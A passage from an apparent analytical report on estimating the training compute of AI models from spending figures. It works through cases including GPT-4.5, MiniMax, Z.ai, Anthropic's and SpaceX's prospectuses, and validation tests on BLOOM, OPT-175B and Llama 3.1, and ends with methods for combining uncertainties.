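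Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) gives a lower figure, saying that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. The article used round numbers to make it easy to follow how new post-training methods could match the performance of a model with ten times as much pre-training. A footnote to the sentence giving these costs says that xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million and that GPT-4.5 was probably in a similar range but slightly lower. It would be hard to describe $200 million as slightly lower than $500 million, so the footnote is the better guide to what Epoch AI believed.

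### Why the published compute figure is lower

Epoch AI's list of large models, which dates from about the middle of 2025, gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The entry appears in a group of models whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. The four figures compare as follows, at 35% utilization and, except for the hardware estimate, $2 per chip-hour:

| Basis | Cost | H100-hours | FLOP |
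|---|---|---|---|
| Press report of a six-month run | $500 million | 250 million | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Middle of the hardware ranges | $390 million | 185 million | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Illustrative pre-training cost | $200 million | 100 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Benchmark scores | $103 million | 51 million | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

The hardware estimate is 3.6 times the benchmark estimate. An error of that size is not unusual for the benchmark method, which was off by factors of 1.1 to 5 in Epoch AI's tests. The method is also least reliable for a model this large. The largest model in those tests was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the method underestimated its compute by about a third when Epoch AI left it out of the data. Estimating compute for anything larger requires extending the curves beyond the data. The curves are S-shaped and flatten near the top, where a few points in a score can correspond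 to a large difference in compute.

GPT-4.5 was also a poor performer for its scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the release was widely seen as disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A method that infers compute from performance will underestimate the training compute of such a model.

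The benchmark estimate may instead be too high, because training methods improve. A newer model needs less compute to reach a given score, so curves fitted to older models will overestimate its compute. Epoch AI gave this as its reason for not applying the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. If GPT-4.5 also benefited from better methods, the estimate from its scores should be even lower than 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an error in that estimate alone is less able to explain the gap.

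The hardware estimate may also be too high. With 185 million chip-hours, the benchmark figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would mean a utilization of just under 10%, which is implausibly low for pre-training by a leading developer. But some of those hours may not have gone into the released model. Seetharaman's sources described at least two large runs, and OpenAI may have abandoned or restarted one of them on the same cluster. If half the chip-hours went to a failed attempt and utilization was 20%, the released model would have taken 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the benchmark figure. The cluster could also have done other work part of the time.

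That combination is possible, but it needs two unfavourable assumptions. The hardware estimate rests on physical evidence about this model, so it deserves more weight than a curve fitted to smaller ones. Epoch AI's September 2025 footnote, which came after the list, also supports the higher figure. Its cost of slightly below $500 million is close to the hardware estimate and nearly five times what 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost at $2 an hour. A reasonable central estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a range from 1 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶.

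Applying Grok 4's compute per dollar to OpenAI's spending on GPT-4.5 would probably overstate the compute. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and dividing by its $500 million cost gives 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. That rate would raise the estimate for GPT-4.5 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But OpenAI rented its chips, and at 40% utilization the rate implies a price of only $1.42 per H100-hour, well below what one-year contracts cost in the spring of 2024.

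Whether GPT-4.5 exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP depends on which estimate is used. The benchmark figure puts it below the threshold. The middle estimate of chip-hours puts it above the threshold at any utilization over about 15%, if all of those hours went into the final run.

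## From a company's accounts to a single model

The GPT-4.5 estimate started from one cluster and one run. Company accounts instead give total spending for a quarter or a year, across every model and every customer. The most reliable accounts are in a prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. Auditors check its annual figures and investors can sue over errors, so it is better evidence than an executive's remark. But most of the spending in it is unrelated to any one training run, and an estimator has to subtract that part first.

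### The procedure

1. Check that the company has already spent the money. Filings also contain commitments and forecasts, which are often many times larger.
2. Separate research from serving users. If the accounts give only one total for compute, that total is an upper limit on research.
3. Separate rented compute from owned hardware. A year's rent pays for that year's chip-hours. For owned chips, use the year's depreciation and electricity instead of the year's purchases, and pair them with an ownership cost per chip-hour.
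4. Convert the currency at the average rate for the period of the spending.
5. Shift the window. Money spent this quarter pays for models that come out later.
6. List the models released in the shifted window and divide the money among them, using known training details where they exist and otherwise size or commercial importance.
7. Take the share that went to final training runs.
8. Convert the result to FLOP with the price, peak rate and utilization.

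The conversion comes last because the published shares for step 7 are shares of dollars, not of FLOP.

The shift in step 5 matters because spending grows quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic's spending quadruples each year and OpenAI's triples. At those rates, moving the window by one quarter changes the total by about 41% for Anthropic and 32% for OpenAI. Epoch AI uses a one-quarter delay as a rule of thumb, but GPT-4.5 probably finished training in September 2024 and came out five months later.

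### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI showed investors financial documents in September 2024, and The Information and The New York Times reported their contents. Epoch AI took three figures from those reports: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years".

Amortizing a cost means spreading it over several years of accounts, so a $1 billion charge implies that OpenAI spent more. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of annual research compute. Epoch AI combined the two lines because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes training from research.

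The two-year schedule is a guess. A three-year schedule would make the research line $3 billion and the total $6 billion. Doubling also assumes that the whole charge came from 2024's spending. If some of it came from 2023's spending, OpenAI spent less than $2 billion on research compute in 2024.

The documents also predate the end of the year, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI checked the total against OpenAI's revenue, which was around $3.7 billion. The company was losing a lot of money, so it must have spent well over $4 billion, and serving costs of $1.8 billion would leave a plausible margin of about 50%. This check supports the rough size of the total, but not the split between training and research.

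OpenAI owned very few chips in 2024, so nearly all of this was rent, and step 3 needed no work. For the final runs, Epoch AI looked at models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, estimated compute ranges for most of them, and converted those ranges into dollars. For instance, it estimated 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and a much wider range, 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, for the video model Sora Turbo. It put the o-series reasoning models at 1% to 30% of the compute of the base models it presumed they were built on.

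The final runs came to about $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion research budget. GPT-4.5 accounts for roughly four fifths of that, using the middle estimate of $390 million from the previous section. GPT-4.5 alone would have taken 2.6% of the budget with all three of its inputs at the low end, and 24% with all three at the high end. The 9.6% figure therefore depends mostly on how accurately Epoch AI assessed one cluster in Arizona.

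### MiniMax and Z.ai

The two Chinese companies went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings gave research compute as a separate figure, so Denain and Wu did not have to guess at the split between research and serving. The accounts did not cover all of 2025. They used the latest four quarters available for each company and again moved the release window one quarter later:

| Company | Research compute | Period of spending | Models released | Share on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
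|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | Q2 2024 – Q1 2025 | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | Q4 2024 – Q3 2025 | 2025 | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | Q3 2024 – Q2 2025 | Q4 2024 – Q3 2025 | 12.3% | $27 million |

Z.ai reported its spending in yuan, and Denain and Wu converted it at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the average rate for 2025. Half of the spending was in 2024, but the exchange rate changed too little for this to matter.

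MiniMax uses only cloud services for research, so its figure is complete. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, but its figure covers only what it paid outside providers. Its true research spending was therefore somewhat higher, so the 12.3% is too high if the final runs are priced correctly. Denain and Wu think the missing amount is small, since Z.ai's disclosures suggest that it does its core training on other companies' machines.

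When a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they counted the base model's compute once. An estimator who divides a company's training bill among its models has to do the same, or the models' shares will add up to more than the bill.

In each simulated case, Denain and Wu drew one price and one utilization from the ranges given earlier and applied them to every model. A company that pays a high price for one run probably pays a high price for all of them, so drawing separate values for each model would have let the errors partly cancel and made the total look more certain than it is.

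The video model Hailuo 02 affects MiniMax's result more than any other model. MiniMax disclosed too little for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu put the model's training cost at a median of $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They describe the $18 million as about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for the year, although it is 56% of the $32 million that their own share implies. They defend the size of the estimate by noting that the Hailuo product brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025.

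Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This estimate is too low, as Denain and Wu acknowledge, because it leaves out Hailuo's final runs but still counts Hailuo's experiments in research spending. If Hailuo's fraction of research spending matched its fraction of revenue, the share for the other models would be about 18%. A Hailuo 02 run at the top of its interval would raise the company's share to almost half.

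### Using a share on another company

Converting MiniMax's $32 million (22.6% of $141 million) into FLOP doesn't give an independent estimate of its training compute, because Denain and Wu got the $32 million by converting FLOP estimates into dollars. They used roughly $2.12 per chip-hour and 23% utilization, the geometric means of the simulation's price and pre-training utilization ranges. Converting back with those values gives roughly their original estimate, about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for all of the year's models together. Using $2 and 40% utilization instead gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which doesn't match their estimate.

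The same goes for Z.ai and most of OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 is a partial exception because its cost estimate is based on the number of chips and training days. Applying OpenAI's share to its bill would therefore mostly return an estimate of chip-hours.

The shares add new information only when an estimator applies them to a different company. The three cases allow a crude test of this. Applying Z.ai's 12.3% to MiniMax's bill gives $17 million for final runs, little more than half of Denain and Wu's figure. Applying MiniMax's 22.6% to OpenAI's bill gives $1.13 billion, more than twice Epoch AI's figure. Using another company's share can thus produce an error of a factor of about 2.4 even when the research bill is exact, and the figures treated as correct in this test are themselves estimates.

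Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can spend a larger share of their money on final runs because they can copy what has worked elsewhere and skip many experiments. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, fits this idea. Z.ai doesn't, because its share is close to OpenAI's despite a budget less than a twentieth the size. With only three companies, and one of them so dependent on Hailuo, there is no good reason to use different numbers for followers and leaders. A range of 10% to 23% covers all three.

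Anthropic in 2024 is a reasonable test case, because a research figure exists and Epoch AI did not use it to compute the shares. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* quotes a report in The Information that the company spent $1.5 billion that year on servers for training AI models. If final runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of that, they cost $144 million to $339 million. After the one-quarter shift, the window includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the $42 million used earlier as the centre of "a few tens of millions", the two cost $85 million together, which is below the low end of the range and leaves money for other models. If each cost $90 million, their total would exceed the low end.

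If we assume $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, and ignore the Google and Amazon chips that Anthropic also uses, the range converts to 1.0 × 10²⁶ to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for all the models in the window.

How the training bill is defined could matter as much as which company is chosen. If Anthropic's "training" corresponds only to OpenAI's $3 billion training line and excludes research, the comparable share for OpenAI is 16% rather than 9.6%. That share gives $240 million, near the middle of the range.

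The same article contains two numbers that would have been poor substitutes. Anthropic's 2024 bill from Amazon's cloud, $1.35 billion, covers serving as well as training and leaves out every other provider. According to The Information, more than half of the company's cash burn (its cash payments minus its receipts) was a one-off payment for access to data centres, and the chip-hours it bought might come years later.

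### SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX filed its prospectus in May 2026. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (Manuel, 2026) explains that the company owns xAI, which develops the Grok models and owns the social network X. The AI segment in SpaceX's accounts combines both businesses. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the segment had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, and Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports a loss of $2.5 billion for that quarter.

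Adding the loss to the revenue gives total costs of about $3.3 billion. This is a loose upper limit on the segment's research compute expense for the quarter, since it also includes X's staff and the cost of answering Grok's users. If all of it had been research compute, final runs would have cost about $760 million at a 23% share.

The larger number in the filing is capital spending on AI, which was $7.72 billion in the same quarter. It is more than twice the segment's costs because the accounts record a chip's cost gradually, as the chip depreciates. Spread evenly over five years, $7.72 billion comes to $386 million a quarter. Treating the purchases as that quarter's training budget would therefore overstate their cost for the quarter by a factor of 20.

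Some of that hardware does not train Grok. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reports that SpaceX's two Colossus data centres provide about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity and both train and serve Grok. SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic under an agreement that runs until May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Depreciation on the rented chips belongs to SpaceX's AI segment even when they are training or running Claude.

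For an owner such as SpaceX, the power capacity in watts may be more useful than the dollar figures, because it gives an upper limit on the number of chips without requiring their price.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, with a notice on its cover that the contents are incomplete and may change. The company amended it a week later.

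EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. The company's more visible $80.7 billion loss for the same period is the wrong figure to use, because $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing financial instruments such as convertible notes, not from spending. Staff costs are listed separately, so the compute and infrastructure figure needs no correction for salaries.

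Nearly all of it must be rent, because Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports capital spending of only $482 million for the half-year. That will change as Anthropic sets up its own data centres. Forlini puts the rent on the five-year equipment leases for them at $125.2 billion before interest. Leased equipment can appear in the accounts as depreciation and interest instead of rent.

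The cost of serving users is a much larger source of uncertainty. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports a third-quarter compute bill of $9.9 billion against revenue of $17 billion. If serving users cost 50% of revenue, as it roughly did for OpenAI in 2024, only $1.4 billion was left for research. If it cost 30%, research got $4.8 billion. Applying the lowest and highest of the three final-run shares gives between $134 million and $1.1 billion for the quarter's final runs. This eightfold range does not yet include uncertainty about price or chips.

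Even a published split of compute spending might be imprecise. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* summarizes an interview in which Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, described software that lets the company shift the same chips between model development, internal use and customers. The split therefore depends on how the company records each chip's use.

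The accounts do set an upper limit. In early March 2026, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on rented B200s, the best rate found earlier for that chip. At that rate, $9.9 billion would buy 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Anthropic is unlikely to have used more than that for training in the third quarter, but this limit is 140 times California's threshold and rules out hardly any claim someone might make about a Claude model's training compute.

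### A total sworn in court

Rao also described Anthropic's total revenue as "exceeding $5 billion" in an affidavit on 9 March 2026 for the company's lawsuit against the US government. *Anthropic's Revenue Discrepancy*, by jorisw, relays the writer Ed Zitron's complaint that this contradicts the $19 billion Anthropic had claimed in public.

The later prospectus suggests an explanation. Parekh lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, which add up to just over $5 billion. Rao's total probably ran to the end of 2025, and the $19 billion was probably a recent month's sales multiplied by 12.

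A declaration of cumulative compute spending needs the same care. If it is worded like Rao's, it gives only a minimum, and the total may leave out the last months before the declaration was sworn. It also covers several generations of chips, so no single price or peak rate fits it. It can set an upper limit on the sum of all earlier training budgets if the estimator knows roughly how far the true total is above the minimum. Two such totals with known end dates are more useful, because their difference is the spending between those dates.

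### Commitments and projections

Most of the large figures reported in 2026 are for money that nobody has spent yet. As of late October, OpenAI had not published a prospectus, and Parekh expected its share sale in 2027. The nearest substitute is a presentation the company prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cites the Financial Times for the presentation's contents.

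| Company | Amount | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $9.9 billion | Spent in the third quarter of 2026 | Dina |
| Anthropic | $630 billion | Seven infrastructure contracts, 70% of it non-cancellable | Tully |
| OpenAI | About $600 billion | Target given to investors in February 2026, to 2030 | Stan |
| OpenAI | About $856 billion | Projection from July 2026, for 2026–2030 | Stan |

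*Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports a still larger figure from Anthropic's amended filing, with commitments of more than $895 billion, of which about $448 billion falls due before the end of 2030. The commitments due by then average over $100 billion a year, compared with about $40 billion a year when the third-quarter bill is annualized.

The two OpenAI figures may not measure the same thing, since the February target was for compute and the July projection was for computing power and infrastructure. Stan also points out that partners finance much of the construction, so part of the $856 billion may never appear as OpenAI's own spending. By August the projection was about $750 billion, 龙 reports in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, an article from a Chinese financial news site. None of these totals separates research from serving.

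Dividing a projection evenly across its years also gives the wrong annual figures. A fifth of $856 billion is $171 billion, but Brockman testified in the spring that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Most of the projected spending falls in later years, when a dollar will buy a different, unknown amount of compute.

Signed contracts are firmer than projections, but some can be cancelled long before their full value is spent. The agreement between Anthropic and SpaceX, announced in May, was worth up to $45 billion over three years, but either side can reportedly cancel it with 90 days' notice. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic is therefore committed to only about $3.75 billion at any given time, a twelfth of the announced value. Estimators can use such commitments to gauge how much capacity a company expects to have in 2028, but not how much compute went into a model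 it has already released.

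## How far off the result is likely to be

Few models allow a direct test of the conversion because developers rarely publish both the cost and the compute of a training run. Cottier and colleagues found independent records of both for two models, BLOOM and OPT-175B. A talk by an Amazon engineer provides both figures for a third model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a known compute total and approximate chip-hours but no itemized bill, so it can be used to test only the step from chip-hours to operations.

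The three dollar-based tests start from the reported cost alone and use the same defaults: $1.71 per A100-hour, the 16-bit peak rate and 40% utilization. They divide any cost that includes experiments by 2.2, the median development factor. The correct answer comes from counting six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Starting figure | Estimate (FLOP) | Count (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ count | Error from chip-hours | Error from utilization |
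|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, experiments removed | $3 million ÷ 2.2 | 3.6 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 0.93 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
| BLOOM, whole sum | $3 million | 7.9 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.26 |
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | 5.2 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| Amazon's 200-billion-parameter model | $65 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.7 million H100-hours | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.78 | – | 0.78 |

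The last two columns multiply to give the overall error. An error from chip-hours means that the price or the share was wrong.

### BLOOM

ITPro Today's *Meet BLOOM* reported that the project received a $3 million compute grant. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the model has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, which comes to 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate with experiments removed is only 7% lower, but the close match is luck.

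GENCI, the French agency that owns the supercomputer, donated the computing, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, so nobody paid $3 million for it. BigScience, the research group behind the model, had applied for 5 million GPU-hours. If the $3 million was the value of those hours, each was worth $0.60, and the assumed price of $1.71 was almost three times that. The final run took 1.08 million hours, or 22% of the total, so the assumed share of 45% was about twice the actual share. The actual utilization was 32%, not 40%. The high price lowered the estimate, and the other two errors raised it again.

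The project's own cost figure was less stable than the grant. In *Training cost estimate*, teven changed the model's public page from "Equivalent of $7-15M" to $2–5 million in cloud computing, including preliminary experiments, to match equivalent cloud prices at that scale, according to teven. With the defaults above, the old range converts to 2.2 to 4.6 times the true compute, while the new range converts to 2.4 × 10²³ to 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which includes the true value.

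The final run's share of a project also depends on whether it is measured in energy, GPU-hours or operations, as BLOOM shows. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) attributes 37% of the project's energy to the final run. The whole project used 3.46 million GPU-hours, 2.2 million of them on older V100s, while the final run used only A100s. The final run therefore took 31% of the GPU-hours but about 51% of the operations that all the chips could have performed at peak. The 63% that Cottier and colleagues describe as compute spent on other models matches the energy breakdown. Measured in operations, BLOOM's development factor was probably closer to 2 than to 2.7.

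Much of the other work failed. Apart from the final run, the largest item was a model with 104 billion parameters, which used 23% of the energy. Its training lasted several months, and Hugging Face calls it "a complete failure".

Even the correct answer takes some care to establish. Cottier and colleagues cite 1,161,261 A100-hours at 150 trillion operations per second. That would make 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, 1.6 times the count from parameters and tokens. Both *BLOOM* and GENCI give 1,082,990 hours. GENCI describes a speed of 156 trillion operations per second as sustained, but *BLOOM* gives it as the speed of the fastest configuration. These speeds probably also count recomputed work, which would inflate them by a third. Slow periods could account for most of the remaining gap.

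Luccioni and colleagues also observed GPU utilization "nearing 100%". That figure measures how much of the time the chips were busy. The conversion formula uses the share of peak arithmetic they achieved, and substituting the utilization figure would triple the compute estimate.

### OPT-175B

Meta's training log gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour for 992 A100s, a total of $1.98 million. If OPT-175B trained on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, the model it was meant to replicate, it took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying the chip-hours by Meta's reported speed of 147 trillion operations per second gives 4.2 × 10²³. The second estimate is almost exactly four-thirds of the first, as expected if Meta's speed includes repeated forward calculations.

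Most of the error comes from the price. The price implied by Meta's log is $2.52 per chip-hour, so dividing the cost by $1.71 gives 1.5 times the actual number of hours. At $2.52, the estimate would have been only 12% too high.

Cottier and colleagues underestimated Meta's $1.98 million bill by about 25% using rental prices and 65% using ownership cost. They suggest that the cluster cost more per hour than they assumed, or that the $2,500 figure in the log was only approximate. An outsider who converted the bill to chip-hours at their ownership cost would have overestimated the chip-hours by a factor of 2.8.

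The bill may also leave out time when the cluster was not training. *OPT 175B*, a page of technical notes, gives the job's uptime as between 51.7% and 58.9%. If the 793.5 hours cover only active training, the job occupied the cluster for 56 to 64 days, which would cost $3.4 million to $3.8 million at $2,500 an hour. Converting this larger bill with the same defaults would overestimate the compute by about a factor of three.

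According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, Meta's team had still more computing than that, with an allocation of 1,024 GPUs for three months, or about 2.2 million GPU-hours. The 793.5 hours of training used about 36% of those GPU-hours. If the team used the full allocation, the development factor would be 2.8, somewhat more than the "roughly 2x" in Meta's paper.

### Amazon's 200-billion-parameter model

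*Constraint-Driven Innovation* (Hamilton, 2024), a talk to database researchers by a senior engineer at Amazon, describes a training run on Amazon's cloud without naming the model. The model had 200 billion parameters, all used on every token, and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, which gives a count of 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run took 48 days on 13,760 A100s and cost about $65 million.

The details are consistent with one another. A cluster drawing 10.3 megawatts for 48 days uses 11.9 gigawatt-hours, as Hamilton reported. The run used 15.9 million chip-hours, so the cost comes to $4.10 per chip-hour, the same as the list price used in the GPT-4 case. Amazon apparently valued its own chips at the full price it would charge a customer.

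Someone who knew only the $65 million cost would not see any of this. The default price of $1.71 gives 2.4 times too many chip-hours. The assumed utilization is also 1.5 times too high, because the run reached only 27% over the 48 days, which include time lost to faulty machines. Together, these errors put the estimate above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, when the model's true compute was less than half the threshold.

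Using ownership cost, the usual rule for a company that owns its chips, would have given a worse estimate. At $0.72 per A100-hour, $65 million converts to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 8.5 times the true figure. Estimators should therefore be reluctant to assume ownership cost for a company whose business is renting out chips, since its staff have a list price and may well use it.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Epoch AI puts the model's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, calculated from its parameter count and the amount of training data. A slide from Amazon Web Services (2025) lists the training as 54 days on 16,000 H100s, or 20.7 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, those hours give 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 22% too low.

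To finish in 54 days, Meta would have needed a utilization of 51%, slightly above the usual range. The 54 days more likely cover only part of the run. At 40%, the full run would have taken about 70 days and cost $53 million at $2 per chip-hour. If an executive said that such a model had cost "hundreds of millions of dollars", converting even $200 million at that price would give nearly four times the true compute. The remark would make sense only if it included costs beyond the training run or if chip-hours cost much more than $2.

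### What went wrong most often

The assumed utilization was too high in all three dollar tests and for DeepSeek-V3, where the same method overestimated the compute by about 20%. Actual utilization in the four runs was between 27% and 36%. A default of 33% would have reduced the error from a factor of 1.7 to 1.4 for OPT-175B and from 3.6 to 2.9 for Amazon's model, but it would have worsened BLOOM's estimate to 0.76 times the count.

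The assumed price caused larger errors than the assumed utilization. It was too high for donated time on a public supercomputer and too low for the two commercial clusters. Three models are too few to establish a typical error, particularly since developers that publish such details may differ from those that don't. For a new estimate, it is better to work out the error from the uncertainty in each input.

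### Combining the uncertainties

A cost conversion multiplies and divides its inputs, so factors describe its errors better than percentages or dollar amounts. "Within a factor of 2" means between half and double the central value. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the standard rule for adding independent errors then applies:

combined factor = exp √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²]

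Each f is chosen so that the true value of one input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of f of its estimate. If the errors are roughly log-normal, the true training compute also has a 90% chance of being within the resulting factor of its estimate.

Suppose the scope is uncertain by a factor of 2, the price by a factor of 2 and utilization by a factor of 1.5. The squared natural logarithms of these factors are 0.480, 0.480 and 0.164, which add up to 1.125. The square root of that sum is 1.061, so the combined uncertainty is a factor of exp(1.061), or about 2.9. A central estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP would have a 90% interval from 3.5 × 10²⁴ to 2.9 × 10²⁵.

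Multiplying the three factors would give an overall factor of 6, which overstates the likely error because independent errors rarely all reach their limits in the same direction. An interval that wide would contain the true value more than 99% of the time.

The rule also shows which input deserves more research. Learning the exact utilization would reduce the combined factor only from 2.9 to 2.7, whereas learning the exact price would reduce it to 2.2. If the reported cost is vague, it needs its own factor. For example, "a few tens of millions of dollars" adds a factor of 2.1, which raises the total from 2.9 to about 3.7.

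### Uncertainty in ownership costs

Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval for the ownership cost of a training run of 0.3 to 4 times their estimate for GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for Google's TPUs. They obtained both intervals by drawing each input at random from a plausible range and recalculating the cost many times. For example, they let the cost of a server vary from 1.3 to 2.1 times the cost of the chips inside it.

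The estimates for BLOOM and OPT-175B fall within the GPU interval. The cost based on the grant was about 1.5 times the ownership estimate for BLOOM, and the cost based on the log was about 2.8 times the ownership estimate for OPT-175B.

The interval describes a calculation that starts from chip-hours, which Cottier and colleagues consider uncertain by a factor of 3. A conversion from dollars to compute estimates chip-hours instead, so copying the interval would wrongly count their uncertainty as an input and make the range too wide. Removing that factor with the rule above leaves roughly a factor of 2, about the same as the uncertainty Cottier and colleagues give for the price of a GPU. The uncertainties in scope and utilization then need their own factors.

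An uneven interval for the price per chip-hour also reverses when converted to compute, because the calculation divides by price. If the true price could be 0.3 to 4 times the assumed one, the true compute could be 0.25 to 3.3 times the estimate.

### When errors are correlated

The rule assumes that errors in the inputs are independent, which is often false. An executive who wants a model to sound expensive may report a cost that includes experiments and salaries and also values the chips at list price. An outsider who assumes the figure covers only the final run, with chips at a contract price, will then overestimate the compute for both reasons.

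If the errors in scope and price always moved together, their logarithms would add directly, and the combined factor in the example would rise from 2.9 to 4.2. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 3.5. If a high price always came with a narrow scope, the two errors would instead cancel, leaving only the factor of 1.5 for utilization.

A single cause can affect several inputs. For example, allowing for hardware faults in both the price and the utilization counts the lost hours twice and makes the interval too wide.

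Correlated errors can matter less when comparing models, because using the wrong price for two models from the same company changes both estimates by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew 2.4 times a year at ownership cost and 2.5 times a year at rental prices, even though the rental figures were about twice as high. However, adding up ten models estimated at one wrong price gives a total that is off by the same factor as each estimate.

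### When to use separate scenarios

A wider error band can express uncertainty about a quantity that varies continuously, such as utilization. But scope and chip generation each have only a few possibilities, and an estimate that falls between them may not match any real case.

If a model reportedly "cost $60 million", that figure could be the rent for the final training run or the price of a whole cluster. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $60 million in rent gives 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $32,000 per installed chip, $60 million buys 1,875 chips, which would perform 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at the same utilization.

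With factors of 2 for price and 1.5 for utilization, each estimate has a 90% band of about 2.2 either way:

| Reading | Central estimate (FLOP) | 90% band (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the final run | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ to 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Purchase of the cluster | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

The geometric mean of the two estimates is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which lies outside both bands. Publishing it with a wide interval would present one of the less likely values as the best guess.

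Giving each scenario a probability is more useful. If the estimator thinks there is an 80% chance that the $60 million was rent, the chance that the model exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP is about 82%. Nearly all of that 82% comes from the rent scenario, since the purchase scenario has only about a 13% chance of exceeding the threshold. If someone later finds out what the money paid for, readers can drop the wrong scenario without repeating the calculation.

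The same applies to an unknown chip. The $10 million run in 2023 could have used A100s or H100s, and the two estimates are close enough that a database with room for only one number can use their geometric mean. A written estimate should still give both, because one photograph of the server room could show which chip was used.

### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI sorts the estimates in its database into three grades, each defined by a 90% interval:

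| Grade | True value within a factor of | How an estimate qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | Developer reports the details, or only utilization has to be assumed |
| Likely | 10 | Other details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31 | Estimate rests mostly on plausible ranges for unreported details |

Epoch AI gives MedBERT, a medical language model that took a week to train on one V100, as an example of the middle grade. The developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix circuits, and these details could change the compute by a factor of four.

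The combined factor of 2.9 is just narrow enough to qualify as Confident. "Likely" is still the safer grade for most conversions from cost, because the factor itself depends on guesses. The rental-price estimate for Amazon's model was off by a factor of 3.6, even though the $65 million figure was specific and came from a senior employee. The ownership-cost estimate for the same model was still within a factor of 10, and all the other dollar tests in the table were within a factor of 3. An estimate based on a remark whose scope is completely unknown may belong in the Speculative grade, particularly if the remark could refer to one training phase or a whole cluster.

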